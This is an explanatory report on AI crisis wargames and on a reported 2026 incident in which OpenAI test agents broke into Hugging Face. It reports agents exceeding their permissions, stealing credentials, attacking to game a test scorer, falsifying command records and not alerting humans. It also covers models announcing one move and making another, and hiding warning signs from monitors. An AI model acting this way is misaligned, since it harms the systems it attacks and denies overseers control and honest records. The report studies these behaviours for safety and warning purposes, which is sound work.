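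A broader RAND synthesis draws on 26 games RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026. They used five scenarios: Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, European Energy, and one about energy and geopolitics on the Korean Peninsula. Their common theme is a period when people might lose technical control of AI while the economy falters and institutions lose public trust. In this view, loss of control is also a problem for electricity companies, employers and local government, which would have to keep working while specialists dealt with the AI. The synthesis examines what participants thought institutions would need before and during such a crisis, and which early decisions would matter most.

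Repeating games with varied scenarios can reveal needs that a single dramatic story would hide, such as a reserve communications network, which would help in a blackout, a cyberattack or a rogue-AI emergency. But the 26 games shared five scenarios, and the same organisation chose the crises and ran the games, so the results are not independent. Several reports may also draw on some of the same sessions, so readers can't add up their totals. Difficulty in naming the attacker recurs in Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency and Societal Warfare, but all three scenarios make the attacker hard to identify. This shows how players handle that difficulty but gives little evidence of how often they would face it.

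### Rehearsals at AI companies

The crisis exercises at AI companies that Curi reported for Axios in October 2026 deal with another problem, the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. The companies have not published rules, player lists or results that outsiders could learn from, and Curi's account is not evidence that they have rehearsed a fight against one of their own systems.

Unlike RAND's players, company staff know how their models work, where the computers are and who can switch them off. Officials know which laws they can use and which hospitals need power first. If each group rehearses alone, neither learns whether the other will respond when called. In May 2026, leaders from several AI laboratories joined senior officials from six federal agencies and congressional staff at a retreat that Sunnylands (2026), a conference centre in California, held with RAND. The programme included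 a "cyber surprise" exercise.

### When a player takes the AI's part

The AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI development, has a tabletop exercise in which a person plays the AI. This player draws the AI's goals from a distribution that includes harmful goals, acceptable ones and mixtures of the two. Others play governments, AI companies and the AI safety community. The other players can't assume that the AI is hostile, and its player may have reason to help them, deceive them or do both in turn.

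The exercise begins late in the development of AI. One version starts about nine months before superintelligence, so a government has little time to build new institutions. The players track how much computing power each group has. In one game, the five largest groups of AIs controlled roughly 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Thousands or millions of smaller AIs had other goals, but they could do little more than cause trouble and raise the alarm.

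One participant has described two games with opposite outcomes. In the first, the American president was competent and very worried about AI, and led an international agreement to pause its development. The human side won easily. In the second, the competent and worried leader was China's, who would accept neither the risk of human extinction nor American dominance through AI. But the United States and its leading company were less concerned, and the AIs won easily.

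Bargaining power explains part of the difference. The United States had more computing power, so if talks failed it could carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of losing control to the AI. China therefore had reason to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the benefits. When China wanted the pause, it had little to offer an American government that expected to win anyway. In the first game, China could not even persuade Brazil, an economic partner, to support its alternative proposal, because Brazil feared opposing the United States. The organiser thought China's player could have been bolder in the second game, and wanted to try again to see whether China could win by pressing harder for a deal early on.

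Two games are too few to show how likely an American-led pause would be to succeed. Even if a coin toss decided each game, two games would end in opposite ways half the time. Between the games, the organisers also changed which government was worried, and the AI may have had different goals. The participant's explanation is still plausible because it identifies a mechanism that other people can examine.

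The second game is more informative about what an AI might do short of an open attack. Its AI sought power but kept to certain ethical limits. In their safety tests, the companies looked mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided, so they missed the problem. AIs gained influence by advising important people and exploiting their disagreements. Some advisers could then persuade people to change the written rules for the AI's behavior, so that even an AI that faithfully followed its rules could end up with more dangerous ones.

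Control of the computers mattered too. During a power struggle inside an American company, players fought over who could physically reach them and write the AI's standing instructions. AIs with different instructions also came into conflict with each other. At one point missiles destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because each month's production of new chips was a larger share of what remained. A plan that ended with the attack on data centres would have missed this consequence.

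The participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game. Unlike Intelligence Rising, the exercise lets the other players respond to an AI that makes choices, but someone still has to decide how persuasive it is.

### What a human can represent

A person playing an AI can represent its goals and the behavior that follows from them. If the AI wants to keep running, its player can look for computers beyond the company's control. If being discovered would hurt the AI, she can hide, wait and tell each government what it wants to hear. She can also use abilities she doesn't have herself if the rules describe them. For example, an umpire can give her extra actions, let her read other teams' messages or let her run many copies of the AI at once.

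This fits the distinction between predicting an opponent's success and predicting its moves, which Arbital calls Vingean uncertainty. The player can say that the AI tries to persuade a minister without knowing which argument would work, and the umpire can roll a die to decide whether it succeeds. But the umpire has to choose the odds, and the AI will look formidable if he sets them at 90 per cent and harmless if he sets them at 10. A striking victory may therefore reflect his opinion of AI persuasion more than anything the player discovered.

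A person playing an advanced AI can't devise a strategy beyond human ability. If she proposes an unfamiliar weapon or a new kind of computer attack, the umpire may reject it because he doesn't understand how it would work, or accept it because an advanced AI ought to be able to do it. Either way, no one learns whether the method exists. It is also easier to state how many copies of the AI are running than to act them out, because one person can't follow a million conversations, notice a pattern across all of them and adjust each one within a second.

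The person playing the AI may also get its motives wrong in less obvious ways. She may grow bored with waiting, enjoy a dramatic betrayal or feel sorry for a friend across the table, while the AI might have none of these feelings. She may also assume that it fears being switched off as a person fears death, although it might accept the loss of one copy if another could finish the work. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that American players struggled even to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Playing an unfamiliar kind of mind is presumably harder.

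These errors can make the AI in a game too weak or too strong. The person playing it has ordinary human ability and may miss a winning strategy, while a generous umpire may give her powers that no AI will have. A win for the human side is therefore poor evidence that its defences would work against a more capable opponent. A win for the AI can be more useful if it depended on a weakness that the other players recognise, and not on powers granted by the umpire. For example, the AI player might win by sending a false order that two agencies accept without checking. An AI more capable than her could presumably find the same weakness, and the agencies can fix it without settling how capable AI will become.

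### Findings that can leave the room

The most reliable findings from tabletop games are the ones people can check outside the game. If players can't say who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, a lawyer can read the relevant law and an official can call the operator. If they ask for a way to contact Beijing when ordinary networks are down, governments can find out whether one exists.

Disagreements are informative for a similar reason. When one player in Two Moonshots wants to race and another wants an agreement, the facilitator can ask what each expects an early lead to bring. The group may find that they disagree about how quickly a rival could copy an AGI. Intelligence officers and economists can study that question, but a vote on whether to race would not reveal it. Players' requests for information can also change how a government spends money. In Robot Insurgency, they pointed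 to a need for teams that could quickly examine an unfamiliar AI agent, with help from the companies that understand such systems.

Players' requests don't show which capabilities matter most, because players in a two-hour meeting can ask for backup systems, new laboratories and a secure telephone line without paying for any of them. They may also want something only because the scenario has just made them notice they lack it. RAND plans further games that will give players some of the capabilities earlier groups requested. If players who can identify the attacker quickly still make the same poor decisions, that capability was less valuable than it seemed.

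Counting game outcomes can't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is. If a designer writes ten crises and AI agents escape in nine of them, the 90 per cent figure reflects the designer's choices. Playing each crisis a hundred times would give a better estimate of how players respond to it, but not of how likely agents are to escape in the real world.

The selection of players also biases the results. Suppose that 20 per cent of officials would support an international pause, and that supporters are four times as likely as other officials to accept an invitation to an AI exercise. Half of those who attend will then support a pause. Running more games with players recruited in the same way would give a more precise estimate of support among attendees, but would not bring that estimate closer to 20 per cent. Organisers could reduce the problem by inviting a random selection of officials and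 recording who refused, but busy people would still decline, and the results would still depend on the crisis the designers chose.

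## What happens when AI systems play the wargame themselves?

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person plays the AI. Other researchers have instead given AI systems the parts of presidents, advisers and whole governments. In the study that drew the most attention, the systems resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. The figure's relevance to a real conflict depends on how the researchers set up the games, since the players knew only what the researchers told them about each crisis.

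### How a language model takes a turn

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, plays by replying in text to a written briefing. The organisers' program sends it the briefing, which describes the country or leader it has to play, the crisis and the form its answer must take. The program then picks out the move from the model's reply. Once someone has decided the outcome of the move, the program adds it to the briefing for the next turn.

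The model keeps no memory between turns, so its only record of the game is the briefing the program gives it each turn. The designers decide what the briefing includes from earlier turns. If they include only the last five, a model whose opponent broke a promise on the first turn will have no record of it by the seventh.

The designers also choose whether players pick actions from a menu or write their own in free text. A menu makes the results easy to count and compare, but a player can't propose a compromise that the designers left out. Free text lets a player propose anything, but someone has to judge what would follow. A second language model can do this quickly and cheaply, but it may share the players' biases. If it tends to assume that shows of force succeed, players who use them will do better in the game.

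### Two experiments from 2024

In each game in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The copies could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Fixed rules changed each country's military strength and other measures, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, summarised the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 games in total. The scenarios began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

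All the models built up their armed forces, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. Most models' average escalation scores rose, but few of the increases were statistically significant. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the ten games that began without an incident, GPT-3.5 used them about 12 times in total and Meta's Llama-2-Chat four times. GPT-4-Base used them about 20 times per game, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." It is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

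The escalation score can be misleading. Rivera and colleagues gave 4 points for posturing and 60 for a nuclear strike, so 15 acts of posturing count as much as one strike. In the scenario without an incident, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, although of the two only Llama-2-Chat launched nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher partly because it took about three times as many actions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts, who played a wargame in 21 teams. The teams advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first recommended how to use a new AI weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models played the same game separately, without human players, 80 times for each version of the instructions. One model wrote the discussion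 for a whole team.

GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on eight. Some of that agreement may reflect the small number of human teams, which meant that only large differences counted as significant. If half the experts chose an action, a model's rate had to differ by roughly 24 percentage points. Where the models differed from the experts, they were not always more aggressive. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon fire by itself, but both models were also more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon.

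The models were poor substitutes for individual people. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in the models' decisions when they described the team members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. They also noted the "farcical harmony" of the simulated discussions, which therefore lacked the disagreement that may have made Green's role-plays accurate.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes games between three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had each pair play six games and each model play one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

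The players led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each had a number hidden from the models, such as 80 for a major conventional assault, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

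Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The win columns below leave out games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or more | Announcements that matched its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 50% |
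| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 75% |

At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games, which is the reported 95 per cent. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In 16 games, or 76 per cent, at least one side went as far as threatening the enemy's cities.

Payne calls everything from 450 upwards tactical nuclear use, but two of the actions above that level are threats, so a game could count as tactical nuclear use without a nuclear explosion. He mentions only three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so this probably affects few games. Accidents also count, and two of the three all-out nuclear attacks happened because an accident escalated a lesser action that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Gemini chose the third deliberately, on the fourth turn of its game.

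### What the models wrote about their reasons

The models wrote about 780,000 words explaining their moves. In one game, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win the rights to a supply of rare minerals. GPT-5.2, behind on the last turn, wrote that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited strike and won. Claude, playing a declining power, wrote that accepting its rival's gains would "trigger cascade effects globally". Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait".

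Much of this repeats the briefings. Payne had told the declining power that backing down would set off a cascade of challenges around the world, and he had profiled one of the leaders as unpredictable. In another scenario, he told the players that they would probably survive if they struck first but faced annihilation if they hesitated. People who read the same briefings might also have escalated, but no human teams played these games.

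The scoring favoured escalation too. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, not even a symbolic one, which Payne finds alarming. But a player who made a concession would lose territory to any opponent who didn't, and the models could see the results of earlier turns. The game also left out the truce, time or help from allies that a real government may get in return for giving way.

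Different models behaved differently under the same briefings and scoring, so these can't fully explain the results. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while the two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at signalling for 40 turns. Each model's distinctive habits also persisted whichever side it played.

At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record of recent turns but did not adapt. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down, with opponents de-escalating after only 25 per cent of 268 actions at the nuclear level.

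Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The change in its behaviour is stronger evidence that deadlines matter. The highest action it took in a game rose from a median of 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening cities and giving a final warning). However, the deadline games also used different scenarios, some about national survival, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

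Payne suspects the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. He thinks it gave GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

A model's explanation is also weak evidence of why it acted. Payne had each model write its assessment before choosing a move, then fed the assessment back to it. This makes it harder for the model to invent a reason afterwards, but doesn't prove that it chose the move for the reason it gave. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often accurately described how its restraint was losing the game, then chose restraint again.

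### Training, goals or the rules of the game?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's and Kahn's, are mostly about threats and resolve. Far less has been written about how to end a limited nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they express their doubts in private meetings whose records rarely become training text.

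Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar cause two years earlier and said it needed testing. But Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 experiments, told Politico that "we don't really know why" the AI "is always playing Curtis LeMay", The Decoder reports. LeMay was the Air Force general who objected to the Sigma games.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected to see the same escalation but at first did not. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, both played by AI. In the first, the players set their own aims and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players found a way out of the crisis without even a demonstration. In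 the third, the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals in a game rather than from the models, but they say they ran each version too few times to settle the cause. Their games also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, since the players set their own goals in the first two versions and wrote their moves freely in all three. The third version suggests, though, that free text alone doesn't prevent escalation.

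Each explanation fits only some of the results. Changing Red's instructions mattered more than it should have if training text alone were responsible. Goals alone don't explain why GPT-5.2 stayed calm against itself in a scenario that led Claude and Gemini to threaten cities. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base in the 2024 experiment suggests that the training a model receives after it has learned from text also matters. Most plausibly, training gives each model certain tendencies, and the goal and the scoring determine which of them appear.

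League and Dawson propose to test this with one model and one scenario, in four versions that vary only whether the players choose from a menu and whether they receive a goal. Playing each version 42 times, for 168 games in total, would be enough to detect a large difference. A program could run these games in hours, but repetition would not correct a bias in the model.

League and Dawson also noticed that a model may repeat history instead of reasoning about the game. In their Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. A wargame of a nuclear crisis modelled on the Cold War could have a similar problem, although Payne's players departed from history by using nuclear weapons.

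### An AI plays Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame at George Mason University's National Security Institute in which 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which took the role of Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in waters near Svalbard where Norway has the sole right to drill.

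The organisers gave the model a list of Russian institutions, each with a weight. Putin's regime had the largest weight, and the defence ministry's rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. A penalty for escalation reflected the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. On each of the five turns, the model had to make one national decision covering military, diplomatic, economic and information measures. The NATO players had 30 minutes to choose a response by majority vote. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

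When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. The NATO players split between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. An opponent that can divide an alliance is useful in an exercise, whether or not Russia would have made the same moves.

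Afterwards, the NATO players and four outside specialists on Russia judged how believable the moves were. They recognised the preference for ambiguous and deniable pressure, but many found the model too rational. It made no nuclear threats, sent no personal messages between leaders and never overreacted to a humiliation. It escalated in small, predictable steps, and its plans never suffered from corruption or poor communication. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no clear Russian aim. It also made factual mistakes that the gamemaster's check missed. It offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy, and cited a maritime safety treaty as the basis for a kind of exclusion zone that the treaty doesn't provide for.

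The reviewers also wanted to know why the model had chosen each move. The organisers had asked it for a short rationale but not for the alternatives it had rejected, so its explanations mostly described what a move would achieve.

These experts thought the model showed too much restraint, whereas Payne had found too little. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty, so here too the model's behaviour followed its instructions. The experts' approval is also limited evidence, because they judged whether the moves looked Russian and could not check what Russia would have done. A fairer test would mix the model's moves with those of human specialists playing Russia and have reviewers rate them without knowing which were which.

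### From playing a state to being an opponent

Governments will probably use these models as advisers before they face them as enemies. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but strategists already use such systems to support decisions. The Livermore result comes from only a few games, but it matters for this use, because an official who asks a model how to settle a dispute on her country's terms may get far more dangerous advice than one who asks what the options are. She could ask both questions and compare the answers.

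We can learn much less from the games about a conflict with a rogue AI. In every game, a person wrote the model's role and chose its side. Claude tried to win territory for an invented state because Payne had assigned it that state. The 95 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often an AI would attack people to pursue its own goals. No model in these studies played a rogue AI, and one that did might simply imitate the rogue AIs in novels and films.

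The skills that models showed in these games are more relevant than the aims they pursued. Payne's format let them announce one thing and do another, and they did. A system with goals of its own could deceive people in the same way. The models also misjudged each other. Twice, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing or restraint on the same turn that GPT-5.2 destroyed it. An AI might also misjudge people, and in Fearon's model such errors can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid.

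A model may also notice that it is in a test. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. But the countries were named after colours and the actions came from a list, so a capable model could recognise a game. It might then escalate because nobody can get hurt, or behave well because its developers may be watching. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten, and escalates in 80 per cent of the crises it takes for games and 10 per cent of those it takes for real. Researchers would measure a rate of 73 per cent, although the rate in a real crisis would be 10 per cent. A model that escalated mainly in crises it took for real would be dangerous but look safe in tests. More realistic material would help, but researchers could not rely on asking the model what it believed, since its answer might be wrong or dishonest.

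The results also go out of date quickly. GPT-3.5 was among the most violent models in the 2024 experiment, but GPT-4, which the same company released within months of it, never used a nuclear weapon. ChatGPT 4.0 was already old when it played Russia, and the makers of Payne's three models have all released newer ones since. Researchers can rerun the same game on each new model, which would at least show whether a tendency persists. To learn what a model does to pursue goals nobody gave it, they have to look at its unauthorised actions outside games.

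## Would anyone recognise the start of such a conflict?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents were responsible, although its staff had seen signs of trouble since May. Strategists since the Second World War have studied similar failures to recognise warning signs.

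### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who worked at RAND, examined the best-known case in her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. The Americans could read Japan's diplomatic cipher in 1941, yet the attack that December surprised them. Wohlstetter found that they had received plenty of true signals. In September, for example, Tokyo had told its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and much of the evidence pointed to South-East Asia, which Japan attacked as well. Wohlstetter called the misleading material noise, and it was easy to separate from the signals only after the attack.

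People also interpreted signals to fit what they already expected. When Washington sent Hawaii a warning in late November, the army commander there prepared for sabotage. His men parked their aircraft close together so that they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, radar operators reported a large group of aircraft, and the officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers due from California.

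The historian David Kahn disagreed with Wohlstetter's diagnosis. He argued that better analysis would not have revealed the attack on Pearl Harbor, because no intercepted message had mentioned it. Planners could face either problem with AI. An AI that acts among thousands of faulty but harmless programs is hard to distinguish from them, and one that hides its preparations may leave no signal to find.

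### What one sign is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, shows how much harmless incidents weaken the evidence from a warning sign. Suppose investigators look into 1,000 odd incidents involving AI agents, and ten of them are the start of a real bid for power, so the prior probability is 1 per cent. A warning sign, such as an agent tampering with its own records, appears in 80 per cent of the real cases and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The investigators will see it in eight real cases and 99 harmless ones, so the probability that a case with the sign is real is 8 in 107, or about 7 per cent.

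A second sign with the same rates multiplies the odds by eight again. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 8 to 99 after the first sign, and reach 64 to 99 after the second, which is a probability of about 39 per cent. A third sign would raise it to 84 per cent. This works only if the signs are independent, so two alerts from the same software fault should count as one.

If the opponent learns to hide the sign until it appears in only 10 per cent of real cases, it will be equally common in real and harmless cases. Neither finding it nor failing to find it will then help investigators tell them apart. Without this concealment, failing to find the sign would have reduced the probability that the case was real from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If the opponent hides the sign so well that it appears in only 5 per cent of real cases, finding it becomes weak evidence that the case is harmless.

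Investigators should therefore value signs that harmless systems almost never produce, even if dangerous ones don't produce them often. A sign that appears in 20 per cent of real cases but only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones raises the probability that a case is real from 1 per cent to about 67 per cent, although four in five real cases won't show it.

False alarms are likely to become more common. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life as companies connect agents to complex systems. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee. Agents have already leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code. If false alarms became ten times as common and real bids did not, the sign in the first example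 would raise the probability of a real bid to less than 1 per cent.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the trouble to May, when the company accidentally gave some agents tasks during training that needed files they couldn't reach. One agent left a note in an internal store of software packages that many agents shared, asking for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that were supposed to be working alone. The table shows what people or monitoring tools noticed after that.

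| Date | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
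| 5 July | The package store had failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests within six hours and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

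Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The alert of 27 June was hard to interpret because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. Suppose network scanning occurs in 90 per cent of dangerous runs and 60 per cent of harmless ones. If the probability that a run is dangerous starts at 1 per cent, an alert about scanning raises it only to 1.5 per cent. Messages between agents that should have been isolated were a better warning sign, because a properly working test would not produce any.

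People at OpenAI knew about the messages, but the knowledge did not reach everyone who needed it. An internal team saw the board in May, and responders saw it in June. In early July, the leaders responsible for dealing with incidents still did not know about it or did not understand its significance. Wohlstetter found that in 1941, too, different offices held different pieces of the evidence. If three teams each know of one sign like the one in the invented example, each will put the probability at about 7 per cent, while someone who knew of all three would put it at 84 per cent.

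### How long it took to name the attacker

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the company shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI, unaware that it was the source of the attack, then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

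Attribution took nine days from the break-in, four days from Hugging Face's announcement and 55 days from when an OpenAI team first noticed agents breaking the rules. In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, players learned after one week of game time that AI agents were behind the attack. That is close to the nine days in the real case, but OpenAI had advantages that a government might lack. It owned the computers the agents ran on and had records of what they did, the victim cooperated, and the agents made little effort to hide from people. A rogue AI on rented computers in several countries would be harder to trace.

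Hugging Face was able to cut off access without knowing who was attacking. That ended the break-in but did not stop its source, and on 19 July agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. This second intrusion triggered the alert that led OpenAI to the source of the attack. Without it, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the source, or Hugging Face might have found it first.

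The same delay could be dangerous between states. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, investigators there might have found the name of an American company's server and concluded that the American government had ordered the attack. American officials could truthfully have denied it, but for several days they would have had no other explanation.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of the agents on the board had tasks that turned out to be impossible.

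In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data. The agents had found another way to work out the data, but after reading a paper about the test, they believed that an automated scorer would check their records and fail them for using the wrong method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

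The investigators used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 sought shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 aimed to help other agents. Many had several goals, but the main one was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier records for about 30 per cent. OpenAI's report emphasises the search for solutions more. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. All the accounts describe an attempt to pass a test.

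The pattern of participation supports this. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents that wanted power for its own sake would have had a reason to join whatever their task was. This isn't conclusive, because an agent with an easy task would also finish sooner and have less time to find the board.

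The agents' reasoning is better evidence than the explanations models gave in Payne's nuclear games, because the agents wrote it while they worked and seemed to assume that the scorer would not look at it. But there was far too much for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was one of the two models involved in the attack, and about 5 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of it. They say it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and once failed to say clearly that an act was malicious. They did not notice it lying but could not rule that out.

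OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The investigators spent six days at its offices and could not query the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. Nor did they examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the more important question for anyone planning for a conflict.

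### Was it a small bid for power?

Some of what the agents did looks like more than cheating. One agent with a large budget took over research from an agent that was running out of time, then gave out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the other agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control.

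Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few stopped. According to Wijk and colleagues, at most six considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, and none did. At least 96 agents ran one command while making the record show another, although the cases the investigators found were small tests. However, one agent refused to take part in what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, saying this would manipulate a person.

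Passwords, computers and helpers are useful to an agent whether it is seeking lasting power or just trying to pass a test, so seizing them does little to show which it is doing. The incident is stronger evidence about ability, because the agents organised a large group, passed knowledge to successors and broke into a company without instructions from people. A bid for power might require all of these. The agents did not need a uniquely large system to do this. The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

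### Would a clear alarm come?

Ruthenis predicted that every warning sign would have an innocent explanation, and the months before the break-in fit that prediction. Staff could attribute the agents' behaviour to a hacking test, and it did come from one. But Ruthenis expected an AI to supply a respectable reason for its actions. These agents did not need to, because people's ordinary expectations led them to an innocent explanation.

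A common reply to Ruthenis is that weaker systems will fail visibly before a stronger one can win, and that people will then accept strict limits. The events of July also support this reply. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and cite an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute.

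So people can agree that a system has to be stopped. However, the research model was easy to stop because it was an internal prototype that no customer depended on. Ruthenis had in mind an AGI so useful that shutting it down would always hurt someone.

The disagreement is about whether AI systems will become able to do serious harm before they can hide it. In July, the ability to do harm seems to have come first. The agents could break into a well-defended company, but their efforts to alter records were crude and aimed at a scorer instead of at people. If later systems use better versions of the same techniques against human investigators, a warning sign that once appeared in 80 per cent of real cases could appear in only 10 per cent.

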